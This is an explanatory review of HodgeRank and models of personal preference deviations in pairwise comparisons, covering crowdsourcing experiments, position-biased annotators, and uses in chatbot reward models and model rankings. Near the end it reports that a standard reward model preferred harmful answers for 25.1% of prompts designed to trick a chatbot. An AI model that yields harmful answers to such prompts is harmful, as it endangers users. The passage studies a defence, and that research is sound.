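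This procedure can distinguish the two populations with the same mean flow and within-pair disagreement. With two fixed groups, a person's earlier labels help predict their later ones, so the error on unseen labels falls once deviations appear. If each annotator instead has an independent 60% chance of choosing the item that comes earlier in the order A, B, C, earlier labels don't help with this prediction. Personal deviations then only add noise, so cross-validation tends to stop the procedure before they appear.

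### Four experiments

The researchers tested the model on one simulated dataset and three real ones. They used 70% of the comparisons for fitting and 30% for testing, and repeated the random split 20 times.

| Data | Items | Annotators | Labels | HodgeRank, mean test error | New model, mean test error | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 30 | 500 | 150,494 | 0.1298 | 0.0948 | 27% |
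| Ages of faces | 30 | 94 | 14,011 | 0.5716 | 0.4455 | 22% |
| Image quality, reference image 1 | 16 | 342 in the full dataset | part of 52,043 | 0.5135 | 0.3241 | 37% |
| Colleges | 261 | 340 | 8,823 | 0.8217 | 0.7199 | 12% |

In each dataset, the new model's worst result over the 20 splits was better than HodgeRank's best, so the improvement isn't due to a lucky split of the labels. But every split used the same annotators, so the small spread between runs doesn't show how much the results would vary with different ones.

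The simulation drew each item's common score from a normal distribution with variance 1. Each of the 500 annotators had a 40% chance of a position bias and, separately, a 40% chance of personal deviations. Each supplied 100 to 500 real-valued labels that followed the model's own equation. This tests whether the fitting method can recover deviations that exist, but not whether real people behave as the model assumes.

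The real labels come from the age, image and college tasks, where the researchers also looked for one-sided annotators. The average annotator in the age task gave 149 labels and so saw each face about ten times.

The college data contain far less information about each person. The average annotator gave 26 pairwise labels, which could cover at most 52 of the 261 colleges, so most of that person's deviations had no data behind them. The model found distinct rankings for only seven of the 340 annotators. Xu and colleagues say that others also appeared to differ from the common ranking, but had given too few labels for the difference to be reliable. Seven is therefore a poor estimate of how many people disagreed.

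### How to read the test errors

Xu and colleagues label their measure only "test error", which a reader could easily take for the share of wrong predictions. The simulation shows that it is the squared test error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual labels. Its settings imply the following error for a model that knows the common scores perfectly but ignores personal differences:

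| Source of error | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.3² | 0.090 |
| Position bias | 0.4 × 0.2² | 0.016 |
| Preference deviations | 0.4 × 2 × 0.03 | 0.024 |
| Total | | 0.130 |

The deviations count twice because each comparison involves two items, and 0.03 is their average variance among annotators who have them. The total matches the 0.1298 reported for HodgeRank. No model can be expected to do better than the noise variance of 0.09, so the new model, at 0.0948, removed about 88% of the avoidable error.

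The real labels are +1 or −1, so always predicting 0 gives an error of 1. HodgeRank's error of 0.8217 on the colleges is only 18% lower than that baseline, and the new model's 0.7199 is 28% lower.

If a share q of annotators choose the more popular item in a pair, the best single prediction for everyone is 2q − 1, and its expected squared error is 4q(1 − q). A model that knew the split exactly would have an error of 0.82 if annotators split 71 to 29 on every pair, and 0.72 if they split 76 to 24. For the images, the equivalent splits are 85 to 15 for HodgeRank and 91 to 9 for the new model.

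A method can have a high squared error and still predict most winners correctly. *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) reports that HodgeRank mispredicted 19% of held-out winners on the same image data.

Because the researchers split the comparisons at random, most people in the test set also appear in the training set. The test therefore measures only how well the model predicts further answers from annotators it has already seen. For a new annotator, the model has no deviation and uses the common scores.

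### Taste or one-sided clicking

The new model adds preference deviations and position bias to HodgeRank, and either could lower the test error. If someone always clicks the left-hand picture, the model can predict their labels perfectly once it has estimated this bias, even though the labels contain no information about their taste.

One-sided clicking was common in these data. In the image task, where the left-hand button was the default, the ten annotators with the strongest position bias clicked left 621 times and right eight times.

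These clicks also produced false personal rankings. Of the ten annotators with the most prominent preference deviations in the image task, nine were one-sided clickers. Xu and colleagues explained why in their 2018 paper. If a person's label is +1 whatever appears on the left, a position bias of 1 is not enough to fit it, because the model still adds the difference between the two images' common scores. The fit cancels that difference by setting the person's deviations to minus the common scores. The resulting personal ranking gives every image a score near zero, which is a sign that the person wasn't looking at the images.

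Xu and colleagues report no test with only position bias or only preference deviations in the model, so their results don't separate the two gains. The click counts allow a rough estimate. If the sides are random, the common scores favour the left item about as often as the right. For an annotator with L left clicks and R right clicks, a constant prediction of their usual side then reduces the total squared error by

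(L − R)² / (L + R)

For example, one annotator in the age task clicked left 191 times and right nine times. A constant for that person removes 182²/200, or about 166, from a total spread over 14,011 labels. In their other 2016 paper, on false discoveries, Xu and colleagues list the clicks of everyone they flagged for position bias in these datasets. Adding up the formula over those people gives:

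| Data | Annotators flagged | Estimated reduction from their usual side alone | Reduction reported for the whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages of faces | 17 | 0.06 | 0.126 |
| Colleges | 36 | 0.10 | 0.102 |

Position bias could account for nearly half of the improvement on the faces and all of it on the colleges, where the 36 flagged annotators supplied 23% of the labels. This estimate is slightly high because it uses all the labels, including those that would be in the test set, and because the fitted model may have missed some of the 36. But it also leaves out the further gain from cancelling the common scores for people who always click one side. Personal taste may still have contributed, but the fall from 0.82 to 0.72 is only weak evidence that people's differing opinions of colleges improved the predictions.

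The age results are more favourable to the model, since about half of the gain remains after this adjustment. Some of that half may still come from careless clicking that a constant doesn't capture.

### Small deviations and shared tastes

The group penalty suits a crowd in which a few people differ a lot. It is less suitable when nearly everyone differs a little, because a small deviation may never reach the threshold. *iSplit LBI* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) argues that sparse penalties miss weak personal preferences, which can improve predictions but not by enough to outweigh the penalty. Its model splits each annotator's deviation into a strong part, which is zero for most people, and a weak part that everyone may have. The group penalty applies only to the strong part, while a squared penalty keeps the weak part small. *iSplit LBI* uses the strong part to identify unusual annotators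 and both parts to predict labels.

The 2019 model also allows ties. Each annotator has a personal threshold, and the model predicts "I can't decide" when the difference between two scores, including noise, falls within it. On 9,589 answers about 25 faces, the model predicted a median of 77.9% correctly, against 74.1% for the best method with a single ranking. On 11,012 answers about colleges, the figures were 64.9% and 55.2%. Most of the improvement on colleges came from recognising undecided answers rather than from predicting winners. The comparison left out the 2016 model, so it doesn't show how much the weak deviations added.

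Recommendation systems often assume that there are a few underlying tastes and that each person's preferences are a mixture of them. In the 60/40 example, such a model could learn the reverse ranking once, from all 40 people who hold it. The 2016 model has to learn it 40 times, from each person's labels separately, which is a serious handicap when people give only a few labels each. Xu and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that most people in a crowdsourcing task share one ranking. This is plausible when annotators compare people's ages, where there is a right answer, but harder to defend when they compare colleges, because they come from different countries and may want different things.

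The 2016 paper presents deviations both as a way to understand people's different criteria and as a way to monitor "adversarial" users. The 2019 paper calls annotators with large deviations "abnormal", whether they have unusual views or are trying to attack the system. The equation can't separate these cases because it represents both in the same way.

### The faces aged 46 and 51

The age data could in principle help to separate them, because the true ages are known. Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with eight faces, which the common ranking orders from oldest to youngest as 46, 51, 36, 30, 25, 23, 10 and 2, with only the first two reversed. One annotator, whose ranking differs widely from the common one, puts the 51-year-old above the 46-year-old. Xu and colleagues conclude that the majority is not always correct, and that anyone looking for features that reveal the ages of these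 two faces should consult this annotator instead.

The example shows that a deviation need not be an error, but it is weak evidence that this annotator judges ages well. Someone guessing at random would order the pair correctly half the time, and the researchers knew the true ages when they chose the example. Another annotator in the same illustration ranks the faces almost in reverse. Xu and colleagues call this person adversarial and recommend removing their labels, but someone who thought the question was "who is younger?" would produce the same ranking. Both annotators have large deviations, and only the true ages show that the first judged better than the majority and the second worse.

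The new model's common ranking also reverses the order of the 46-year-old and the 51-year-old. Giving annotators deviations did not correct this error. The model fits scores to people's answers, so if most of them think the 46-year-old looks older, a model that predicts their answers well will also rank the 46-year-old as older.

Test error can therefore fall even if the model ranks faces by age no more accurately. If one annotator consistently picks the younger face, HodgeRank mispredicts nearly all of that person's labels. The new model learns the annotator's reversed ranking, so it predicts these wrong labels well and test error falls. The common ranking might also improve because the wrong labels distort it less, but only a comparison with the true ages could show this.

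The 2016 experiments on deviations include no such comparison other than the illustration. Correcting for one-sided annotators brought the age ranking closer to the truth, but that correction involved only position bias, so it is not evidence that personal rankings are useful.

In *IMDB-WIKI-SbS*, Pavlichenko and Ustalov (2021) systematically tested rankings against true ages, using a larger dataset. They collected 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs from 4,091 workers, who also had to say which of two people was older. They scored each ranking on how well it listed the 100 oldest faces, with more weight on the highest places and 1 as a perfect score. The Bradley–Terry model scored 0.859 and a random order 0.490. They did not test HodgeRank.

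The workers had to spend at least four seconds on a task, and lost access if they failed control questions about people more than 20 years apart in age. Their clicks split almost evenly between left (125,302) and right (124,947). The dataset would still be a poor test of personal deviations, because the average worker judged only 61 of the 250,249 pairs and no two workers judged the same pair. Testing the 2016 model's central claim would require known ages, as in this dataset, and many judgments from each annotator, as in the task with 30 faces.

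## Predicting who wins each comparison, 2018

The 2016 model learns each item's score from comparisons of that item, so it can't make predictions about a photograph or film that nobody has compared. In *From Social to Individuals*, Xu and colleagues removed this limit by computing scores from item descriptions. They also replaced squared error with losses designed for two-way choices. They reported the mismatch ratio, which is the share of held-out comparisons whose winner a model predicts wrongly. Guessing gives a ratio of 0.5.

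### Scores from item features

A feature is a number that describes an item, such as 1 for a comedy and 0 for any other film. If φ_i is the list of item i's features, its common score is a weighted sum of them:

s_i = φ_i · η

η holds one weight per feature, common to all annotators. Annotator u's own score for item i is φ_i · (η + ξ^u), where ξ^u is how much that annotator's weights differ from the common ones. Each annotator can still have a position bias, as in 2016.

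Suppose the common weights are 0.6 for drama and 0.4 for comedy, and Dana's deviations are −0.5 and +0.3, so her own weights are 0.1 and 0.7. When a new drama and a new comedy come out, the drama's common score is 0.2 higher, but the model predicts that Dana will prefer the comedy by 0.6, even though nobody has compared either film yet.

Features also reduce the number of unknowns. In the paper's film data, 420 people and 100 films would need 42,000 deviations, but 18 genres need only 7,560. The drawback is that two films with the same genres always get the same score. For items with features, the penalty also applies to each weight separately instead of to a person's whole list of deviations, so someone can disagree with the crowd about horror films but agree about everything else. The colleges had no features, so each one kept its own score, as in the 2016 model.

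### Losses for two-way choices

When labels can only be +1 or −1, squared error can penalize a correct prediction as much as a wrong one. Suppose an annotator prefers i to j, so the label is +1. If the model predicts a difference of 3, it picks the right winner, but its squared error is (1 − 3)² = 4. Predicting −1, which picks the wrong winner, gives the same squared error, while predicting a tie gives only 1.

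The Bradley–Terry model avoids this by using the logistic curve to turn the difference d into a probability. Its loss for a label of +1 is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of that label, log(1 + e^−d). The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which dates from Louis Thurstone's work in 1927, uses the normal curve instead. It gives an item with a one-point lead an 84% chance of winning, compared with 73% under Bradley–Terry.

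| Predicted difference when the label is +1 | Squared loss | Bradley–Terry loss | Thurstone–Mosteller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.84 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Under squared loss, a win can lower the winner's score. Suppose one annotator ranks three items in the order A, B, C and labels every pair. HodgeRank gives A a score of 0.667 and C a score of −0.667. If a second annotator compares only A with C and also chooses A, the scores become 0.6 and −0.6, because squared loss pulls the fitted gap of 1.33 towards the label of 1. Under the other two losses, an extra win always raises the winner's score relative to the loser's.

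### The four experiments

Xu and colleagues compared their models with HodgeRank and six other methods that fit one ranking for everybody. RankSVM fits weights to put each winner ahead of the loser by a margin. RankBoost, gdbt and dart combine many simple rules or decision trees, RankNet is a neural network, and URLR detects and removes outliers. The table gives mean mismatch ratios over 20 random splits.

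| Data | HodgeRank | Best of the six others | Linear model with deviations | Bradley–Terry with deviations | Thurstone–Mosteller with deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.310 | 0.317 (RankSVM) | 0.189 | 0.180 | 0.182 |
| MovieLens films | 0.436 | 0.422 (gdbt) | 0.332 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Image quality, reference image 1 | 0.187 | 0.149 (gdbt) | 0.109 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| Colleges | 0.311 | 0.314 (URLR) | 0.267 | 0.256 | 0.262 |

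No other single ranking beat HodgeRank in the simulation or on the colleges, so its weakness there comes from using one ranking for everyone. On the films, a better single ranking closes about 13% of the gap between HodgeRank and the Bradley–Terry version with deviations, and on the images it closes a third. HodgeRank minimises squared error rather than the number of wrong winners, so another ranking of the same 16 images can mispredict fewer comparisons.

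The choice of loss matters much less than the personal terms, except on the images, where the linear model did worse on its best split (0.100) than the Bradley–Terry version did on its worst (0.082). On the other three datasets, the two models' ranges overlap.

The simulation's design favours personal models. It has 20 items with ten features each, and 100 annotators who each supply 50 to 200 labels. Each common weight and each personal deviation has a 40% chance of being nonzero, and the nonzero values have the same spread. Only about one annotator in 170 has no deviations at all (0.6¹⁰), which is far from the paper's assumption that most people follow the common ranking. On average, the personal part of a score difference is as large as the common part. The two parts have opposite signs half the time, and the personal part is larger in half of those cases, so it reverses the preference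 in a quarter of comparisons. A perfect common ranking would therefore get about 25% of winners wrong, even without noise or position bias.

The film data come from MovieLens, a collection of ratings from one to five. The researchers selected 100 films and 420 users, and created a comparison whenever a user had rated one film above another. HodgeRank's ratio of 0.436 is not much better than a coin toss, because genre alone is a poor predictor of which film people in general will prefer. Using each person's own genre weights reduces the ratio to about 0.33, which is the paper's clearest evidence that individual taste is predictable. The improvement can't come from people favoring one side when they click, because comparisons built from ratings have no left and right.

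### Films and items the model has not seen

In both the simulation and MovieLens, Xu and colleagues held out a quarter of the items. Every comparison involving a held-out item went into the test set, and the rest went into the training set. With 20 items, five are held out, and 85 of the 190 possible pairs contain at least one of them. The training set contained no comparisons involving these items, so the models had to predict from features.

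With so few new items, the result depends heavily on which ones the split selects. HodgeRank's ratio in the simulation ranged from 0.19 to 0.48 over the 20 splits, while the Bradley–Terry version with deviations stayed between 0.13 and 0.24. The image test was easier in this respect because the researchers held out 30% of the comparisons. The colleges have no features, so the model can't make predictions about a college it hasn't seen.

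In all four experiments, the model was tested on annotators whose other answers it had trained on. A test comparison may involve a new film, but the model has already learned from that viewer's other ratings. Xu and colleagues kept this design in 2019, training on 80% of each person's answers and testing on the other 20%.

As in 2016, a newcomer who has given no labels gets only the common ranking. The 2018 tables don't show how well that common ranking predicts by itself, so it could be better or worse than HodgeRank for a newcomer. Measuring this would require holding out all the labels from some annotators, instead of holding out items or comparisons.

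The paper proposes helping new users by learning how groups deviate from the common preference and assigning each newcomer to a group. The researchers fitted one set of genre weights for each of 21 occupations in MovieLens. Farmers, artists and tradespeople departed from the common preference first, and homemakers, writers and the self-employed last. But the 420 users average only 20 per occupation, so a few people could account for a group's apparent taste. The paper reports no test of whether occupation predicts what a new user will choose.

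### Why one-sided clickers look like people with unusual taste

In the linear model, nine of the ten most prominent personal rankings on the image data belonged to people who kept clicking the same side, because squared loss gives such people deviations that cancel the common scores. The other two models can fit these clicks with a large position bias alone. If common scores differ by at most 2, a position bias of 10 toward the left puts the total between 8 and 12 whichever images appear. Under Bradley–Terry, the chance of a left click is then at least 99.97%, and the loss is almost zero. In the linear model, the same bias would produce squared errors of 49 to 121 on each label. All three models identified the same ten people as having the strongest position bias, but only the linear model also gave most of them the most prominent personal rankings.

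The Bradley–Terry version is therefore more useful for identifying annotators with different preferences. Part of its lower mismatch ratio, however, still comes from predicting careless clicks. The ten most biased image annotators provide a rough estimate of how much. They supplied 629 labels, nearly all for the left. If the 52,043 labels in the full dataset were spread evenly over its 15 reference images, the first image would have about 3,470, and these ten people would have supplied 18% of them. When sides are random, a common ranking gets about half of such labels wrong, which adds roughly nine percentage points to its mismatch ratio. Modeling position bias removes nearly all of these errors.

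That is more than the gap of 7.8 points between the best single ranking (0.149) and the Bradley–Terry version (0.071). The estimate is rough because the labels were not spread evenly, but the image results may contain little or no evidence of personal taste. In the college data, six people who clicked only one side supplied 423 of the 8,823 labels. By the same reasoning, they account for about 2.4 of the 5.5 points by which the Bradley–Terry version beat HodgeRank. This doesn't count the many people who favoured one side less strongly.

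In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues at the Russian search company Yandex also found that the linear position-bias model from the 2016 work on careless annotators performed poorly compared with their own. In their model, each annotator has some probability of judging the items and otherwise responds to irrelevant details, such as an item's side of the screen or its background design. The model suits an annotator who pays attention at first and clicks carelessly when tired. Because it still fits one ranking for everyone, the result supports a nonlinear model of position bias but offers no evidence about preference deviations.

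### A few shared tastes

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to a small number of types, each with its own ranking, instead of fitting each person's deviations separately. *Learning Mixtures of Permutations*, a 2020 paper, argues that such models describe a divided population better than one central ranking does.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, find the types by computing each annotator's net wins for every item, which are the number of times the annotator preferred the item minus the number of times they rejected it. Someone who ranks three items A, B, C and labels all pairs has net wins of 2, 0 and −2, and someone with the reverse ranking has −2, 0 and 2. In the population with a 60/40 split, these lists form two clearly separate clusters. The method then fits Bradley–Terry scores to each cluster.

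Net wins are also the right-hand side of HodgeRank's normal equations, computed here for one person at a time. Wu and colleagues use them because the raw labels are too noisy to cluster. The 261 colleges form 33,930 pairs, and the average annotator judged only 26, so two people with the same taste may have no pair in common. Net wins summarize each person's judgments in 261 numbers, one per college. This removes most of the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it also keeps most of the difference between types, because expected labels are close to score differences.

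Wu and colleagues proved that their method puts nearly everyone in the right cluster if each type of person supplies enough comparisons. When the numbers of people and items are similar, each person needs to make roughly r² comparisons for r types, times some powers of a logarithm. The proof assumes that people of the same type have exactly the same scores. Real people often agree about one genre and differ about another, and putting them in separate clusters ignores what they have in common.

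Low-rank models, which treat each person's scores as a weighted sum of r underlying sets of scores, handle partial agreement better. With five such sets, the college data would need 3,005 numbers (five for each of 340 people and 261 colleges) instead of 88,740 deviations. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015) show in *Preference Completion* that each person must supply at least about r(1 + items/annotators) comparisons, up to a constant. For the colleges and r = 5, that is about nine, well below the average of 26. Their guarantee of success requires this minimum multiplied by a squared logarithm, which is about 41 here.

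Xu and colleagues' model becomes low-rank when it uses item features, although they consider low-rank models a poor fit for crowdsourcing. With 18 genres, each person's film scores are a weighted sum of the same 18 lists, one per genre. These genres are known in advance, while a standard low-rank model has to learn its lists from the labels. The standard model can therefore learn a shared taste that no genre describes, but it can't score a new film without further information.

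Estimating individual scores also does not show how certain they are. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses an approximately low-rank model to test whether a particular person prefers one item to another. It treats this as harder than testing an average preference, and it assumes the analyst already knows r.

### Later tests by other groups

No other group appears to have repeated the four experiments, and newer comparisons of crowd-ranking methods don't always include personal tastes. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares models in which annotators differ in reliability. One of these models multiplies every score difference by a number specific to each person. A small number describes someone who answers almost at random, but no positive number can describe Dana, who consistently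 prefers the cat to the harbour even though the common scores rank the harbour higher.

*Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2019) provides the closest independent support. Its model adds low-rank personal deviations to a common score and, like Thurstone–Mosteller, uses a loss based on the normal curve. Simpson and Gurevych tested it on people's rankings of sushi types and on judgments of which of two arguments is more convincing.

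| Data | One ranking, accuracy | Common score plus deviations, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi, 10 types, 5 training labels per person | 65% | 71% |
| Sushi, 10 types, 20 training labels per person | 65% | 84% |
| Sushi, 100 types, 10 training labels per person | 65% | 76% |
| Arguments, all workers | 71% | 72% |
| Arguments, workers with more than 50 training labels | 72% | 74% |

The sushi labels come from people's full rankings, so side-clicking did not contribute to the gain. Taste in sushi is evidently personal and easy to learn, since a separate model for each person, with nothing shared, reached 83% with 20 labels. Modelling personal deviations added little on arguments, even though the researchers expected people's views on a topic to affect what they found convincing, but it did improve predictions of the crowd's consensus, from 77% to 79%.

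In these experiments, a common score helped most when people had few labels. With five sushi labels per person, removing it from a version of the model without user features reduced accuracy from 70% to 68%. With 20 labels, accuracy fell by one percentage point. Among all workers who compared arguments, many of whom had few labels, removing the common score reduced accuracy from 72% to 68%. Among those with more than 50 labels, removing it did not change accuracy.

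Knowing a person's region, age group and gender made little difference. Given 20 sushi labels per person, the model was 84% accurate with these details and 85% without them. This is some reason to doubt that occupation groups would help much with new MovieLens users, although everyone in the sushi test had supplied some labels of their own.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, November 2026) tested predictions directly on new people, using comparisons of chatbot answers from two collections, PRISM and Community Alignment. Its model has the same outline as the 2018 one, with common weights, a deviation for each person and a Bradley–Terry loss. Instead of genres, it uses 4,096 numbers that an existing language model computes for each answer. Its penalty lets everyone deviate a little instead of keeping most people's deviations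 at zero.

The deviations did not reliably improve predictions on either collection. In Community Alignment, where the median person had supplied 225 comparisons, setting every deviation to zero after the fit changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The researchers also fitted the common weights to 140 people, then learned deviations for 60 others from 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. With five comparisons, predictions were 1.2 points less accurate than with the common weights alone, and using more comparisons gave no improvement over those weights. This test still requires some labels from each new person, as does *PerSPL* (2026), another recent method for personal preferences.

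Eldagla and colleagues checked that their method could detect differences in taste by adding artificial preferences to the PRISM data, with two groups that wanted opposite things. Accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method can detect strong, simple disagreements. It could still miss weaker ones, or tastes that the 4,096 numbers don't capture. Even on fully artificial data with known tastes, it matched only about half of the people to their own preferences rather than someone else's.

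## One common score for language-model answers

Developers of chatbots also collect pairwise judgments. An annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) describes the standard version, which fits one Bradley–Terry model to all annotators' labels, with no term for who gave each label. Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare answers from two models, fit one score per model in a similar way.

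HodgeRank is rare in this field. One 2025 study used it to compute rewards, and one 2026 study used it to rank models. Research on hidden differences between annotators, and on reward models for individuals, concerns Bradley–Terry and other methods instead.

### HodgeRank as a source of rewards

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model replaces the human annotator. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compute rewards from such a model's judgments and uses HodgeRank as one of its baselines. For each question, the model in training writes a group of G answers. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, compares every pair and labels it +1 or −1 depending on which answer it prefers, or 0 for a tie. HodgeRank fits scores to these labels by least squares, and the scores serve as rewards. The training algorithm, GRPO, subtracts the group's average from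 each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

Because the judge compares every pair, the reward is simply

s_i = (wins − losses) / G

Another baseline uses each answer's win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is

1/2 + (wins − losses) / (2(G − 1))

GRPO's rescaling removes the difference between these two formulas, so HodgeRank and the win rate should train the model identically.

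The proposed method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), first orders the answers with a fast approximation to Kemeny's rule. It then discards every judgment that contradicts this order and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. When a group has no cycle, TCR discards nothing, so it also gives the same rescaled rewards as HodgeRank.

HodgeRank and TCR differ only when the judgments contain a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. HodgeRank gives A, B and C a reward of 0.25 each and D −0.75. TCR has to discard one judgment from the cycle. If it drops C's win over A, the scores of A, B, C and D become 2, 1, 0 and −3. But the labels don't indicate which of the three judgments is wrong, so the new order of A, B and C is arbitrary.

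Liu and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B on 1,000 real user queries and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult coding, mathematics and writing tasks. GPT-4.1 judged the results. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the win rate over five training runs.

| Source of rewards | Arena-Hard score (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Rank Centrality | 49.9 ± 0.8 |
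| Plackett–Luce (equivalent to Bradley–Terry for pairs) | 51.5 ± 1.5 |
| Win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Elo ratings | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

TCR leads HodgeRank by 0.4 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.7. TCR did better on coding (53.2 against 51.6), and HodgeRank was slightly ahead on mathematics and writing. HodgeRank's 0.9-point lead over the win rate is also unconvincing. Unless the two baselines treated ties differently, their rewards were equivalent and the gap reflects chance variation between runs. The study also used two other benchmarks but reports HodgeRank's results only for Arena-Hard.

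### Cycles from a single judge

Between 5.0% (GPT-5.2) and 8.2% (DeepSeek-V3.2) of four-answer groups contained a cycle. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce one in 62.5% of groups. All the labels in a group come from the same judge, so these cycles are inconsistencies in one model's judgments, not disagreement between people. Liu and colleagues treat them as random error, though they accept that a judge weighing several criteria could have genuinely cyclic preferences.

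A judge with few cycles is not necessarily accurate. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would have no cycles at all. The researchers tried two prompts with the same criteria, telling the judge to pick a clear winner in the first and to declare a tie whenever it was unsure in the second. With the second prompt, the share of groups with cycles fell from 5.7% to 2.3%, but accuracy also fell, from 82.0% to 76.8%.

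Some researchers keep the cycles instead of removing them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic part to the Bradley–Terry score and requires it to average zero for each answer over all possible opponents, much as HodgeRank's residual balances at each item. But the model still describes one set of preferences for everybody.

Labels from several judges can also conflict because the judges differ. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) uses panels of about 20 judge models and estimates each judge's reliability along with the common scores. Its main baseline, the standard Bradley–Terry fit, treats all judges as equally reliable.

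### Ranking models by correct answers

Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, compared 72 ranking methods on a different kind of data. Twenty models each made 80 attempts at each of 120 competition mathematics problems, and each attempt was marked right or wrong. One model beats another on an attempt if it is right and the other is wrong, and otherwise they tie. The reference ranking was by each model's average accuracy over all 80 attempts.

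With all the data, HodgeRank ranked the models exactly by accuracy on each of the four competitions and on the combined set. This is because, when ties count as 0, model i's wins over model j minus its losses, divided by the number of attempts, equal the difference between their accuracies. If one model solves 60% of problems and another 50%, the mean flow between them is 0.1, whichever problems they solve. The mean flow therefore contains no cycles, and HodgeRank returns the accuracies up to an additive constant.

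Other methods usually produced rankings close to the reference. On the four competitions, their average Kendall's tau with the reference was between 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 means identical orders. A version of HodgeRank that uses log odds matched the reference exactly on only two of the four, and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model did so on one.

Hariri and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry ranking can differ from the accuracy ranking no matter how much data there is. In their example with eight problems, model A alone solves three, A and B both solve three, and B and C both solve two. A has six correct answers, B has five and C has two, so HodgeRank puts A first. The Bradley–Terry model ignores ties and puts B narrowly first, because B won all three of its decisive comparisons with C, while A won six and lost two against C.

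With only one attempt per problem, HodgeRank's agreement with the 80-attempt reference fell to 0.862 on the combined set, which corresponds to about 13 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order. The best methods, including plain accuracy, reached 0.865. The difference of 0.003 is much smaller than the standard deviation between single attempts, which was 0.049. HodgeRank and accuracy would still give the same order in exact arithmetic, so the gap probably comes from rounding errors that break ties between models with equal accuracy.

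These results show that HodgeRank works as a ranking method when outcomes are objective. Nobody expressed a preference, so the results provide no evidence about annotators with different preferences.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what a reward model learns when people disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity or instructions.

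Let p(a, b) be the share of labels that prefer answer a to answer b, across all hidden contexts. With n possible answers, the Borda count in this setting is

BC(a) = (1/n) Σ_b p(a, b)

The researchers proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers in the order of their Borda counts, as HodgeRank does on complete data. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, with every pair equally likely to appear. It also assumes that the model can give each answer any score, with a penalty on large scores that keeps them finite.

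The reason is visible in the condition for the best fit. Setting the slope of the penalised loss to zero for each answer gives

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) + c r(a) = Σ_b p(a, b)

where r(a) is the reward model's score for answer a, σ is the logistic function, c is a positive constant that depends on the penalty, and p(a, a) is 1/2. The right-hand side is n times the Borda count. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every answer, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly, since annotators see a small and uneven sample of the possible pairs.

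The Borda count can work against a minority with strong preferences. In the researchers' example, a chatbot advises students applying to college, and most of its users come from high-income families who don't want to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from a paragraph about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Including the paragraph raises the average benefit by 3.2 units, but 80% of the labels are against it, so the reward model scores answers higher without it.

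No other way of processing the labels could reliably fix this. If the low-income students gained only two units, everyone would give the same labels, but the paragraph would do harm on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that comparisons alone can't always recover the order of average benefit, except when hidden context only adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across answers, as with many kinds of ordinary noise.

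The paper contrasts this with least-squares regression, which does recover average benefit. That regression uses a numerical rating of each answer, so the result does not apply to HodgeRank with labels of +1 and −1. It would apply to HodgeRank fitted to complete rating differences if everyone used the rating scale the same way.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If three people rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, then B comes first with seven pairwise wins to A's six. But if the first three falsely claim to prefer C to B, B drops to four wins and C rises to five, so A comes first. Annotators can manipulate HodgeRank in the same way on these data.

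As a partial remedy, the researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. They tested these on a dataset in which half the labels recorded which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful. In one version of the model, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop made it possible to detect the hidden context without information about which instructions the annotators had followed.

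The researchers also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The standard reward model, trained on the combined labels, preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. Another version of the new model, which judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range, did so for 13.4%. This version was 66.2% accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

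This experiment used conflicting instructions rather than groups of people with different tastes. The method also ignores who gave each label, so a wide range of scores can show that labels conflict, but not that the same people consistently take the same side.

### How often people disagree about answers

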